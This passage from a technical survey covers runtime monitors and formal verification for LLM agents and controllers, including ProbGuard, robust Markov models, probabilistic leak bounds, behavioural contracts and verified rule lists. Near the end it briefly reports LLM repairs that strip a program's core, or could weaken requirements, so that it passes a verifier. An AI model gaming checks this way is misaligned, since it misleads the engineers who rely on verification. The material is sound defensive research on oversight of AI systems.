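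Few studies have tested adaptive reliance on LLMs, but Samani and Atkeson describe early results as encouraging. In one study, an optimiser queried an LLM for suggestions only when its own search stalled, and did so sooner if earlier suggestions had helped. The best values it found were up to 67% higher than those found by an optimiser that relied on the LLM alone.

A good record is no evidence about actions the LLM has never been allowed to take, so ten thousand correct decisions to add copies do not show that it can be trusted with deletions. Samani and Atkeson suggest testing such actions outside operation, for example in a validated simulation. For errors that matter even when they are rare, they recommend an independently verified mechanism that stays in place however reliable the LLM seems. In the web service, a good record could justify having people review undos less often, but not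 removing the block on deletions or changing the switching condition.

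## Monitors that calculate the probability of a violation

AgentSpec and Agent-C return yes or no for each proposed call. This works for a rule such as "never undo a release without testing it first", because a program can look up whether the test took place. It works less well when harm builds up over several individually acceptable steps, or when the facts a rule refers to are uncertain.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that builds up. A household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It turns on the stove, then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Neither action breaks the rule, and a monitor that waits for a violation reacts only when the ten minutes are over. It would be better to intervene while the robot can still get back in time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that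 reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A rule about the order of calls could forbid all email after that first step, but it would also block harmless messages.

### How ProbGuard learns a Markov chain

ProbGuard estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe from its current state. Engineers choose a few predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the system, such as "is the stove on?" ProbGuard replaces each detailed state with the list of answers, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The engineers also specify which abstract states are unsafe and which transitions between them are impossible.

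ProbGuard then counts how often one abstract state followed another in records of the agent's past runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

A transition that never occurred in the records may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition, a correction called Laplace smoothing. If n(i) transitions started in state i, n(i, j) of them led to state j, and k(i) transitions from i are permitted, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

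(n(i, j) + 1) / (n(i) + k(i))

The result is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities reflect how often the LLM makes each choice. The MDP for the web service left the LLM's choice open and gave a bound for every possible choice. The learned chain gives more precise estimates, but they apply only to the LLM that produced the records.

During operation, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so a violation is a state in which the countdown has run out.

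### A small chain by hand

Suppose the operators of the web service choose predicates that distinguish four states during an incident: slow with enough copies running, slow with too few copies, recovered, and down. An incident ends when the service recovers or goes down. Each cell in the table gives the number of one-minute transitions in the records and the smoothed probability.

| From | To slow, enough copies | To slow, too few copies | To recovered | To down |
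|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, enough copies | 29 (0.30) | 19 (0.20) | 48 (0.49) | 0 (0.01) |
| Slow, too few copies | 9 (0.25) | 11 (0.30) | 7 (0.20) | 9 (0.25) |

Let a be the probability that the service recovers without an outage if it has enough copies now, and b the same probability if it has too few. Then

a = 0.30a + 0.20b + 0.49

b = 0.25a + 0.30b + 0.20

The solution is a ≈ 0.87 and b ≈ 0.60. With θ = 0.7, the monitor intervenes as soon as the service has too few copies. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes whenever the service is slow. Without smoothing, a would be 0.89, because the records contain no direct step from "enough copies" to "down". Smoothing matters more for rare states. If the records contained only four transitions from a state with four permitted next states, the added counts would make up half of the total in the formula.

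The calculation needs a time limit. If every recovery is eventually followed by another incident, and every incident carries some risk, the probability of an eventual outage is 1 from every state. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, a violation was certain in the long run because the sensitivity of the data an agent has seen can only rise, so they calculated the risk within a fixed number of steps. In the small chain, the risk of an outage within two minutes is 6.3% with enough copies (0.01 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.25) and about 33% with too few.

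### How much data the estimates need

Wang and colleagues prove that a chain learned from enough data is probably approximately correct (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. A slightly cautious version of their condition is that each state must have been the starting point of at least

(1.1 × B)² × ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

transitions, where m is the number of states. B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the final result. With four states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, each state needs about 310 transitions. With B = 10, it needs about 31,000. The 96 and 36 transitions in the table would not be enough even in the easier case.

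For the household robot, Wang and colleagues calculate that this guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task, but they used 30 per task. For a simulated car, whose state hardly changes from one moment to the next, B was between 10 million and 100 million, which makes the condition impractical. A weaker guarantee, which drops the smoothing and covers only the particular probability that the monitor calculates, would require 185 to 1,016 runs. The car experiments also used 30 per scenario. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the monitor's usefulness and did not certify it, so the theorem does not cover any of the results below.

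### Fewer unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, in a simulator.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the LLM, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

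Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the original task completion. Without a monitor, the rates of task completion and unsafe behaviour add up to 100%, so each run apparently ended in one or the other. With warnings, about 38% of runs ended in neither, and with the strictest stopping rule 87% did. The monitor therefore turned unsafe runs into unfinished ones and stopped many that would have succeeded.

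A warning gives weaker assurance than stopping, but a web service has no safe state to stop in. For such a service, a low probability of staying safe is more useful as a signal to switch to a fallback controller.

ProbGuard's results in the driving experiments depended heavily on the threshold, θ. The experiments used Apollo, a driving system that contains no LLM. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead at θ = 0.7. At that threshold, however, it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms did not distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

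ProbGuard is fast enough for monitoring because the chain is fixed, so it can calculate the probability of a violation for every state in advance and look it up later. This took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

### When the chain is wrong

A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. This is often false for abstract states. Suppose half of the visits to "slow, too few copies" happen during traffic surges, from which the service recovers 90% of the time, and half follow faulty releases, from which it recovers 30% of the time. A chain that cannot distinguish the two cases gives a recovery probability of about 0.6 for both. With θ = 0.5, the monitor would never intervene after a faulty release, even though an outage is likely. More data would make this estimate more precise but not correct it, and the PAC guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

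Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov assumption on 357 runs of an agent that used Claude Sonnet for 40 office and technical tasks. Their chain had five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The current level alone predicted the next one correctly in 75.3% of cases. Adding the two previous levels raised this to 83.6%, and a statistical test clearly rejected the assumption.

Mixing different kinds of task caused a larger distortion. When a single chain covered all tasks, agents at the "mild" level had a 46.3% risk of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. The levels were in the wrong order because many of the "mild" states came from communication tasks. All 100 communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with four of the 90 system administration tasks. Using a separate chain for each task category restored the expected order.

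With these separate chains, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling task would have worked about as well, catching 97% of the violations in the full data set with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The chains may therefore have added little information beyond the category of the task. The violation counts are also uncertain, because the labels were based on which tools an agent used and not on whether an email contained confidential data.

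A learned chain also becomes outdated when the agent changes. ProbGuard learns its chain before operation and does not update it, so a new LLM or an edited prompt makes the old counts less relevant. Dantas and colleagues mention AgentGuard, which instead learns an MDP while the agent operates. It can follow gradual changes, but it has few relevant observations just after a sudden one.

Interventions also change behaviour. If ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt, the LLM may act differently from how it acted in the recorded runs, but the next estimate is still based on behaviour without the warning. A chain learned from monitored runs has the opposite problem. If the monitor always hands over to the scaler when too few copies are running, those runs will contain few outages from that state, and the chain will rate it as safe. Operators therefore need to record where the monitor intervened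 and keep those transitions separate.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Robust Markov models deal with part of this problem by giving each transition a range of probabilities. In the small chain, nine of the 36 transitions from "slow, too few copies" led to an outage, which gives an estimate of 0.25, but the true probability could plausibly be as high as 0.40. If it is 0.40, and the probability of recovery falls by the same amount, from 0.20 to 0.05, the chance of avoiding an outage drops from 0.60 to 0.36, and a cautious monitor uses the lower figure.

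*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) combines such ranges with hidden Markov models, in which the monitor has to infer the state from noisy readings. The monitor calculates the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give for the readings so far. If the true model lies within the ranges, this is at least as high as the risk calculated from the true model and the same readings. The monitor also calculates the lowest risk. A wide gap between the two shows where data are scarce, and the learning procedure collects more samples there.

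Tests of the method used simulated systems, such as an aircraft approaching a runway with ground traffic. In a test with two robots that had to avoid each other, a monitor that used a single value for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the robust monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was greatest in a model with a region that the system rarely visited, where the monitor with single values sometimes calculated a low risk when the risk was high.

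This is only a partial answer for LLM managers. The ranges account for limited data, but not for a missing predicate. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the state variables from the learner, their convergence guarantee no longer applied, and in one test the robust monitor underestimated some risks. Even when the guarantee applies, it ensures only that the ranges approach the true values with unlimited data, not that they contain those values after a limited number of runs. Ranges from old records may also exclude the behaviour of a new LLM. None of the experiments involved an LLM, and the method did not finish within 12 hours on a model with 21,520 states.

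### Two uncertain facts

A monitor may also have only probabilities for facts about the present. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider an agent that wants to send a conversation to an outside service to draft a press release. The policy forbids this if any message contains confidential information. A classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 that the first message, which lists unpublished revenue figures under a project's code name, contains such information, and 0.25 that the second does.

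If the monitor applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately, it treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the policy concerns the probability that at least one message is confidential. If the two events are independent, this probability is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, which is above 0.5.

Independence is itself an assumption. To find the worst case without it, let w₁₁ be the probability that both messages are confidential, w₁₀ that only the first is, w₀₁ that only the second is, and w₀₀ that neither is. The monitor maximises

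w₁₁ + w₁₀ + w₀₁

subject to w₁₁ + w₁₀ = 0.45 and w₁₁ + w₀₁ = 0.25, where all four values must be at least zero and add up to 1. Adding the two conditions shows that the sum to be maximised equals 0.70 − w₁₁. It is largest when w₁₁ = 0, so the worst case is 0.70, which occurs if the messages are never both confidential. If the second is confidential only when the first is, the probability is 0.45. An operator who blocks calls above a risk of 0.6 would allow this one under independence and block it under the worst case.

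When harm requires two failures together, the error from assuming independence can be much larger. Suppose a program that removes personal data fails on 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on each file. If the runs were independent, the probability that both fail would be 1%. But a program that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, and in the worst case the probability is still 10%.

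### The linear program and its cheaper relaxation

The calculation with w₁₁ to w₀₀ is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear conditions. The general version has one variable for every combination of true and false facts. Rules for each tool exclude impossible combinations, such as the rule that a merged file contains personal data exactly when at least one of its sources does. Each initial fact has a range of probabilities, which can come from a Clopper–Pearson bound on the errors of a classifier or tool. Solving the program gives the highest total probability of the unsafe combinations.

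In one of the paper's examples, file A contains personal data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The agent cleans A with a program that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with B and sends the merged file to another company. In the worst case, the probability that this file contains personal data is 0.30, the sum of 0.1 for a failed cleaning and 0.2 for file B. Assuming independence lowers the probability to 0.272, so a monitor that makes this assumption and blocks at 0.30 would allow the transfer.

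The number of combinations doubles with every fact and exceeds a billion at 30. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 465 numbers for 30 facts. They arrange these in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of every real distribution is. Some matrices that meet all the conditions correspond to no real distribution, so the calculated maximum can be too high. It can't be too low, because the relaxation includes every real possibility. If the input ranges and tool rules are right, the relaxation can therefore cause needless blocks but not unsafe approvals.

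### How well the relaxation works

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on recorded agent runs, including 197 sequences of shell commands. They randomly generated the uncertainty about the files and the cleaning program, and used the full linear program to determine which actions exceeded a risk limit. The table shows the share of those actions that each method blocked in the shell command sequences.

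| Risk limit | Separate thresholds | Independence, probabilities drawn from the ranges | Independence, upper ends of the ranges | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.6% | 60.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70.2% | 70.2% | 83.0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 93.9% | 63.6% | 93.9% | 100% |

The 100% follows from the proof, so it is less informative than the relaxation's lack of needless blocks in the tests shown in the table. On a second set of agent runs, 1.7% of the relaxation's blocks were needless at a limit of 0.8, and none were at the two lower limits. The third column exaggerates the harm from assuming independence, because that method also used probabilities below the worst case. When it used the upper ends of the ranges, most of the gap disappeared. Assuming independence can also cause needless blocks. In a test with positive correlation specified among all input files and a limit of 0.2,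 only 60.6% of the actions that the independence method blocked actually exceeded the limit, compared with 98.2% for the relaxation.

The relaxation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for agent runs. But the tests left out the more complicated runs because the full linear program could not provide a reference for them. The tests measured how closely the relaxation matches the exact calculation, not how many leaks it prevents in operation.

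### Attackers and long runs

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume a fairly strong attacker, who knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, and can influence the agent's instructions and data. The attacker cannot bypass the monitor or make a tool fail more often than its stated rate. They suggest that the assumption about failure rates could be justified if the tool receives input only from trusted sources, or if its developers have made it robust to manipulation, but they leave it to others to check whether either condition holds. Both conditions are doubtful for a manager that reads logs.

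Long runs are also a problem, because worst-case probabilities add up quickly. If a manager adds one log excerpt a minute to a report, and each has a 1% chance of containing a password, the upper bound on the probability that the report contains a password reaches 100% after 100 minutes. If the excerpts were independent, the probability would be 63%. The bound is correct, but a monitor that relied on it would then block every attempt to send the report.

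Measuring how often facts are true together can tighten the bound. In the example with two messages, if records showed that both were confidential in at least 15% of such cases, the worst case would fall from 0.70 to 0.55. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses measured frequencies in this way to bound the reliability of several agents working together. With data from four agents, using frequencies for groups of three as well as for single agents and pairs raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%.

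Their measurements also show why it is a poor default to assume that LLMs fail independently. In an experiment with 18,000 two-agent tasks, when both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Some of this overlap may come from the first agent handing its work to the second, but the link between their failures was significantly weaker when the second agent ran a different model. If a manager and an LLM that checks it each failed on 10% of alerts with the same overlap, both would fail on about 9.5% of alerts, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

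### Contracts with a probability and a recovery window

A probability is useful as a guarantee only if it refers to a precise requirement. Contracts that hold in a stated share of runs predate LLMs. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines one that includes the probability distribution of the inputs a component cannot control. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts such contracts to LLM agents, with three parameters, p, δ and k.

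The contract separates hard constraints, which the agent must never violate, from soft constraints, which it may violate for a short time. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if two conditions hold:

- With probability at least p, it meets every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps, and before the session ends.

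For the web service, a hard constraint could be the limit of 4 to 20 copies, and a soft one could be a response time below 500 milliseconds. With one step a minute, p = 0.99, δ = 0 and k = 10, the contract means that the number of copies always stays within the limits in at least 99% of sessions, and that every slow period ends within ten minutes in at least 99%. Because these are separate conditions, the contract guarantees both together in only 98% of sessions.

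The window of k steps is a deadline for recovery. It does not require the agent to meet the soft constraints throughout any k steps, or limit how often the agent violates them. The service could be slow for ten minutes, normal for one and slow for another ten, and still satisfy the contract. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, the agent may also violate one of them permanently, such as the response time. An operator who cares about a particular soft constraint should therefore give it a separate contract with δ = 0.

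Other papers define the same three letters differently, so anyone comparing two such guarantees has to check which definition each one uses. In *AgentAssay* (2026), k is a number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed p and a measure of behavioural change must stay below δ. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) want to combine contracts across layers of a system, and describe 1 − δ as a confidence level in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*.

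Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at 99% of steps. Over 100 independent steps, the probability of no violation is only 36.6%. If the agent recovers from 95% of violations in time, the probability that it recovers from all of them is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. Repaired violations count as successes in this bound, so it applies only to soft constraints. It also falls to zero at 2,000 steps, which the web service's manager reaches in less than a day and a half.

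If a session lasts one day, engineers need 300 days without a failure to support a contract's value of p = 0.99 with 95% confidence. In Bhardwaj's experiments with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and recovery from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100%. Probabilistic contracts are most useful for requirements that no monitor can enforce by blocking a call, such as recovering from a slow period within ten minutes. Engineers can check such a requirement on a learned Markov chain by adding a countdown to its states, as ProbGuard does, but the result is only as accurate as the chain.

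## Controllers written by a language model and checked before use

ProbGuard's chains describe how a particular LLM tends to behave, so they become outdated when a provider replaces the LLM. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the LLM write a controller in advance instead of making live decisions. A verifier checks each controller, and only those it accepts are run. If the verifier proves that a controller meets a requirement, the proof holds even if the LLM that wrote the controller is unreliable. Replacing the LLM later doesn't change the controllers already in use.

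The guarantee still assumes that the verifier works correctly, that the controller in operation is the one it checked, and that the model of the environment is accurate. The controller must also be simple enough to check, so it lacks most of the abilities that make an LLM attractive as a manager, such as reading logs.

### Rule lists for a family of environments

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Arya and colleagues, develops this idea in the most detail. In their main example, a simulated robot on a grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding an obstacle that patrols a fixed path. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

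Each map gives a different MDP, and Arya and colleagues call a set of related MDPs a family. The maps can differ in size and layout, so a controller that lists the right move for every cell of one map would not work on another. The LLM therefore writes a list of rules whose conditions refer to features that apply to any map. For example, a move is "closer" if it shortens the path to the next goal, and "risky" if the robot could slip onto the obstacle's path or into a later goal. The controller goes through the rules in order and follows the first one that allows a move. Conditions may contain no numbers except 0 and 1, which prevents the LLM from hard-coding the coordinates of a particular map.

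A rule list for the web service could look like this:

1. If the service is slow and the latest release is reversible, undo the release.
2. If the service is slow, add a copy.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

With the probabilities from the earlier MDP, this list has a 0.0625 probability of an outage before recovery if releases are reversible, which meets a bound of 0.1. If they are not reversible, the second rule applies and the probability is 0.125, which exceeds the bound. The same list can pass for one member of a family and fail for another, so the manager has to check it on each new member.

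A rule may also allow several actions. The model checker PRISM then calculates the worst case over all permitted choices, so a list that passes meets the requirement whichever permitted action the controller takes. For deployment, Arya and colleagues fix an order of preference so that the controller always takes the same action in the same state, and they verify that version.

### Retain, switch, generate or defer

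Before each run, the manager builds a model of the new map and checks its current rule list against it. If the list passes, the manager keeps it. Otherwise, it checks the other lists in its library and switches to the one that passes by the widest margin. If none passes, it has the LLM generate a new one. If that fails too, the manager defers the run, or PRISM calculates a strategy for this map alone. PRISM could not do this for the grid maps, because it can export such a strategy only when there is a single requirement.

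In the paper's example, the current list reaches the second goal before the third with a worst-case probability of 0.793, below the required 0.8, and no stored list passes either. The manager gives the LLM the new map and three small maps that the current list was written for. The LLM's new list has a worst-case probability of 0.822, so the manager deploys it and adds it to the library.

The LLM usually needs several rounds to produce a rule list that passes the checks. After each failed check, it receives the worst-case probabilities and, for up to three failing requirements, the two states where runs are most likely to go irreversibly wrong. With one early rule list, the robot avoided the obstacle with probability 0.187 instead of the required 0.7. The feedback showed that 19.3% of runs failed from one state, where a rule sent the robot down despite a 15% chance of slipping into the obstacle.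 The LLM added "not risky" to that rule, which removed such moves on every map. The feedback never includes the best move, because the LLM might then write an exception for a single cell.

Arya and colleagues run six or eight separate conversations of this kind, each with up to seven rounds. An ordinary program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two neighbouring ones, and keeps the edits that help. This program uses a faster, approximate check, so PRISM verifies the result again before the manager deploys it.

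### How often the rule lists passed

The LLMs wrote their lists for a few small maps, and Arya and colleagues checked the lists on larger, unseen maps of up to 20 by 20 cells. Some maps had obstacles in random places, and others followed one of three patterns, such as rooms joined by doors. The table gives the average share of unseen maps on which a controller met every requirement.

| Controller | Random maps | Patterned maps |
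|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| First answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees with raw coordinates | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With Claude Haiku 5.5, the lists passed on about 90% of unseen maps, compared with at most 77% for controllers learned by other methods. Much of this success is due to the features, which the researchers wrote by hand. On random maps, adding these features raised the decision trees from 1.2% to 57.7%, more than halfway to the LLM's 91.3%. An operator who wants a rule list for a web service would have to supply equally useful features, and nobody has tested how well the LLM would do with poor ones.

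The LLM's first answers often failed even on the maps in the prompt. They passed on 50% of the random training maps and 37% of the patterned ones, and they never passed on one of two benchmarks based on a Mars rover. The full procedure took about 36 to 64 LLM calls for each set of training cases. When the researchers replaced feedback with fresh attempts, within the same limits, the share of random test maps that passed fell from 91.3% to 77.0%. Earlier studies of tasks without random outcomes had found fresh attempts about as effective as feedback.

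Pac-Man was much harder. The controller chose Pac-Man's direction at crossings while two ghosts moved at random, and the probability of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56. The LLMs wrote their lists for games of 14 to 18 steps. No controller of any kind passed on games longer than 20 steps, including the test games of 50 and 100. Even the best possible strategy for 50 steps would have met the threshold by only 0.009. But without a model checker, an operator who saw the lists succeed at 20 steps would have had no warning that they fail at 25.

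### How fast conditions may change

Once a rule list is running, it responds to each alert almost immediately. The manager needs to recheck it only when the model of the service changes, for example because a new release takes longer to start or the service loses a data centre. In the study, checking one stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. At that speed, searching a library of 20 lists would take 54 seconds, just under the minute between two alerts.

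Generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds (about 13.5 minutes), during which the web service would receive 13 more alerts. If the service's conditions change every ten minutes, the new list will usually arrive too late for the conditions that required it. Operators should therefore have the LLM write lists in advance for situations they can foresee, such as a holiday sale or the loss of half the servers, and add lists generated during operation to the library for later use.

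This worked fairly well on the grid maps. In three hand-picked sequences with 36 runs in total, libraries of three lists covered 30 or 31 runs without new generation. With generation, the manager covered 34 or 35. In 120 randomly drawn runs, the stored lists alone covered 113 to 115.

An LLM is the wrong tool for a map that the robot will visit only once. At every size that Arya and colleagues timed, PRISM calculated a strategy for a single map faster than the LLM procedure produced a rule list. Reusing a list saves time, because calculating a strategy took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. Including the time to generate it, a list took less total time than PRISM after about nine patterned maps of 10 by 10 cells, or three of 14 by 14.

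The system may also encounter conditions that its model does not cover. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Proma and colleagues, 2026) extends the probabilistic model when this happens and then verifies the system's behaviour again. The results are preliminary. Arya and colleagues plan to check stored lists against models updated in this way.

#### How large a model the verifier can handle

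The largest model that Arya and colleagues report checking had 14.1 million states. A few interacting services can exceed that, because their states multiply. Suppose the web service's model distinguishes 17 numbers of copies (4 to 20), 20 levels of traffic, three states of the latest release, and whether the database is healthy. It then has 17 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 2,040 states. Two such services that affect each other have about 4.2 million joint states, and three have about 8.5 billion. Engineers would probably check each service separately, so the proofs would not cover problems that arise only when several services overload a shared database.

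A strict rule list makes checking easier, because the verifier can ignore every state that the controller's permitted actions never reach. The model with 14.1 million states was for Pac-Man games of 100 steps with the LLM's rules applied. Without those rules, PRISM could not build the model, so it could not have calculated a strategy itself, even though it could check the LLM's controller.

#### What to do when nothing passes

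A web service cannot defer its work, so its fallback controller has to take over. The right next step depends on why nothing passed:

- The requirement may be impossible to meet. If a release is irreversible and adding copies is the only other action, every controller has an outage probability of 0.125, and a bound of 0.1 is out of reach. The operator has to permit another action, such as switching off optional content, or accept a weaker bound.
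- A suitable controller may exist without the LLM finding it. This happened on every grid map where the manager deferred a run, and on Pac-Man games of 25 and 30 steps, where all 13 attempts at generation failed. A conventional calculation can then help, provided the model is small enough.
- The verifier may run out of time or memory, in which case nobody knows whether the controller is good enough. Arya and colleagues stopped each check after 900 seconds and counted it as a failure, which is the safe choice. Engineers can try a model with fewer details.

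In all these cases the fallback runs without the guarantee the operator wanted, and if the requirement is impossible to meet, the fallback violates it too. The manager should therefore alert an engineer that the guarantee is suspended.

#### Switching while the service runs

The robot's manager changes controllers only between runs. PRISM calculates its probabilities assuming that one rule list stays in control for the whole run, but a web service runs continuously, so any change of controller would happen mid-run. For example, one rule list might remove copies of the service to save money while another adds them to reduce latency. Each may meet the requirements on its own, but a manager that alternates between them could repeatedly remove copies that have only just started.

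The manager can check the new list from the current state each time it switches, but the permitted risk accumulates with each switch. If each list may cause an outage with probability 0.1 while in control, the guarantee for ten periods in a row allows an outage risk of up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A survey of language models in control systems, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), finds that researchers have hardly analysed whether a system remains stable when an LLM triggers switches between controllers.

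### Schedulers that the Linux kernel checks

Grid maps and Pac-Man differ greatly from a running service. The closest work on real software concerns schedulers, which decide which program each processor runs next. Linux lets users load their own scheduler, including one written by an LLM, while the computer is running, but the kernel (the core of the operating system) verifies the code first. If a loaded scheduler leaves programs waiting too long, Linux removes it and returns to the default one.

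The kernel's verifier proves much less than PRISM does. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Agentic OS* that it covers memory safety and termination but can accept a scheduler that never gives some program a turn. Their system therefore searches the code for such flaws, tests it in a small virtual machine, and releases it gradually, reverting automatically if performance drops. It also keeps a library of earlier schedulers. Without this support, a coding agent produced a working basic scheduler in only one of three attempts, which took 33 minutes and cost $6. With it, generation took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45.

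In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write schedulers for particular combinations of programs. Across 120 configurations, these schedulers improved the main performance measure by an average of 26.5% over the Linux default. The improvements were measured and are not guaranteed under a different load. The kernel's proof does stay valid when traffic changes, because it needs no model of the load. A PRISM proof covers the goal itself, such as avoiding outages, but depends on the probabilities in the model.

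Passing the kernel's verifier was easier than meeting the performance target. Of the 69 attempts in a selection of runs, 12 failed to compile or pass verification, 33 ran safely but missed the performance target, and 24 succeeded.

### Whether the loop must end

An operator who relies on a loop of writing, checking and repairing wants to know that it will eventually produce a controller. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves this for LLMs that write verified programs. It divides the work into four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding invariants for its loops, and completing the proof with a solver. It assumes that each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same fixed probability δ > 0, and that the LLM retries a stage after a failure.

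Let m be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The LLM always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and must repeat the stage, so m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ. Four stages therefore need 4/δ attempts on average, for example 8 if δ = 0.5 and about 13 if δ = 0.3. The loop also ends with probability 1, because the chance of failing k times in a row at a stage is (1 − δ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

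The theorem also gives an incorrect bound on the number of attempts, which operators might use to set a time limit. Under this bound, the probability of needing more than k attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. But a run is unfinished until its fourth success, and the bound does not account for the many ways up to three successes can fall among k attempts. The correct probability is the sum of C(k, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ from i = 0 to i = 3. With δ = 0.5, the constant is at most 8 under the usual definitions, so the stated bound implies that at most 1 run in about 8,000 needs more than 16 attempts. The correct figure is about 1 in 94. In the paper's simulations at δ = 0.5, the slowest 1% of runs took 17 attempts or more, which agrees with the correct figure.

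Those simulations cannot support the theorem's assumptions, because each run consisted of four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes. This is also why all 90,000 runs reached verification and together took about 0.1 seconds of computing time. The simulations used no LLM, and Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

#### When the chance of success is zero or changes

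The formula relies on δ being greater than zero for the problem at hand. *The 4/δ Bound* supports its choice of realistic values with success rates between 36% and 88% from earlier studies, but these are averages over many problems. Suppose an LLM finds a valid invariant at the first attempt for 78% of programs and never finds one for the other 22%. With δ = 0.78, the formula predicts about five attempts for the whole process, but the loop runs forever on that 22%.

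If a requirement is impossible, δ is zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that an LLM given an unreachable performance target will keep repairing code that has nothing wrong with it. They therefore measure performance under the default scheduler first and set the target relative to that. Failures alone cannot show that δ is zero. If each of the 13 failed Pac-Man generations had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Even a positive δ can be too small to help. At δ = 0.01, the expected number of attempts is 400, which takes almost seven hours at one attempt a minute.

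The chance of success also changes from round to round. Feedback raised it in the grid experiments, but repair can also lower it. In an experiment in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a fixed five rounds of repair reduced the share of valid answers to school mathematics problems from 72.7% to 9.7%. The verifier in that experiment was a fallible model. With a sound verifier, the loop can stop at the first controller that passes. Arya and colleagues also keep the best lists from all rounds. Both measures prevent a bad repair from undoing an earlier success.

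A repair loop can also end with a program that passes verification but doesn't do its job. Zhang and colleagues describe LLM repairs that remove the core of a program to satisfy the verifier. If the LLM may also edit the requirements, it can pass verification by weakening them. Engineers should therefore lock the requirements before the loop starts and include some that an inactive controller would fail.

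Because the theorem's assumption is hard to establish, limiting the number of attempts is safer. The loop then always ends, either with a verified controller or with a failure, after which a person takes over. This guarantee is weaker than guaranteeing a verified controller every time, but it holds for any LLM.

### SafePilot and physical systems

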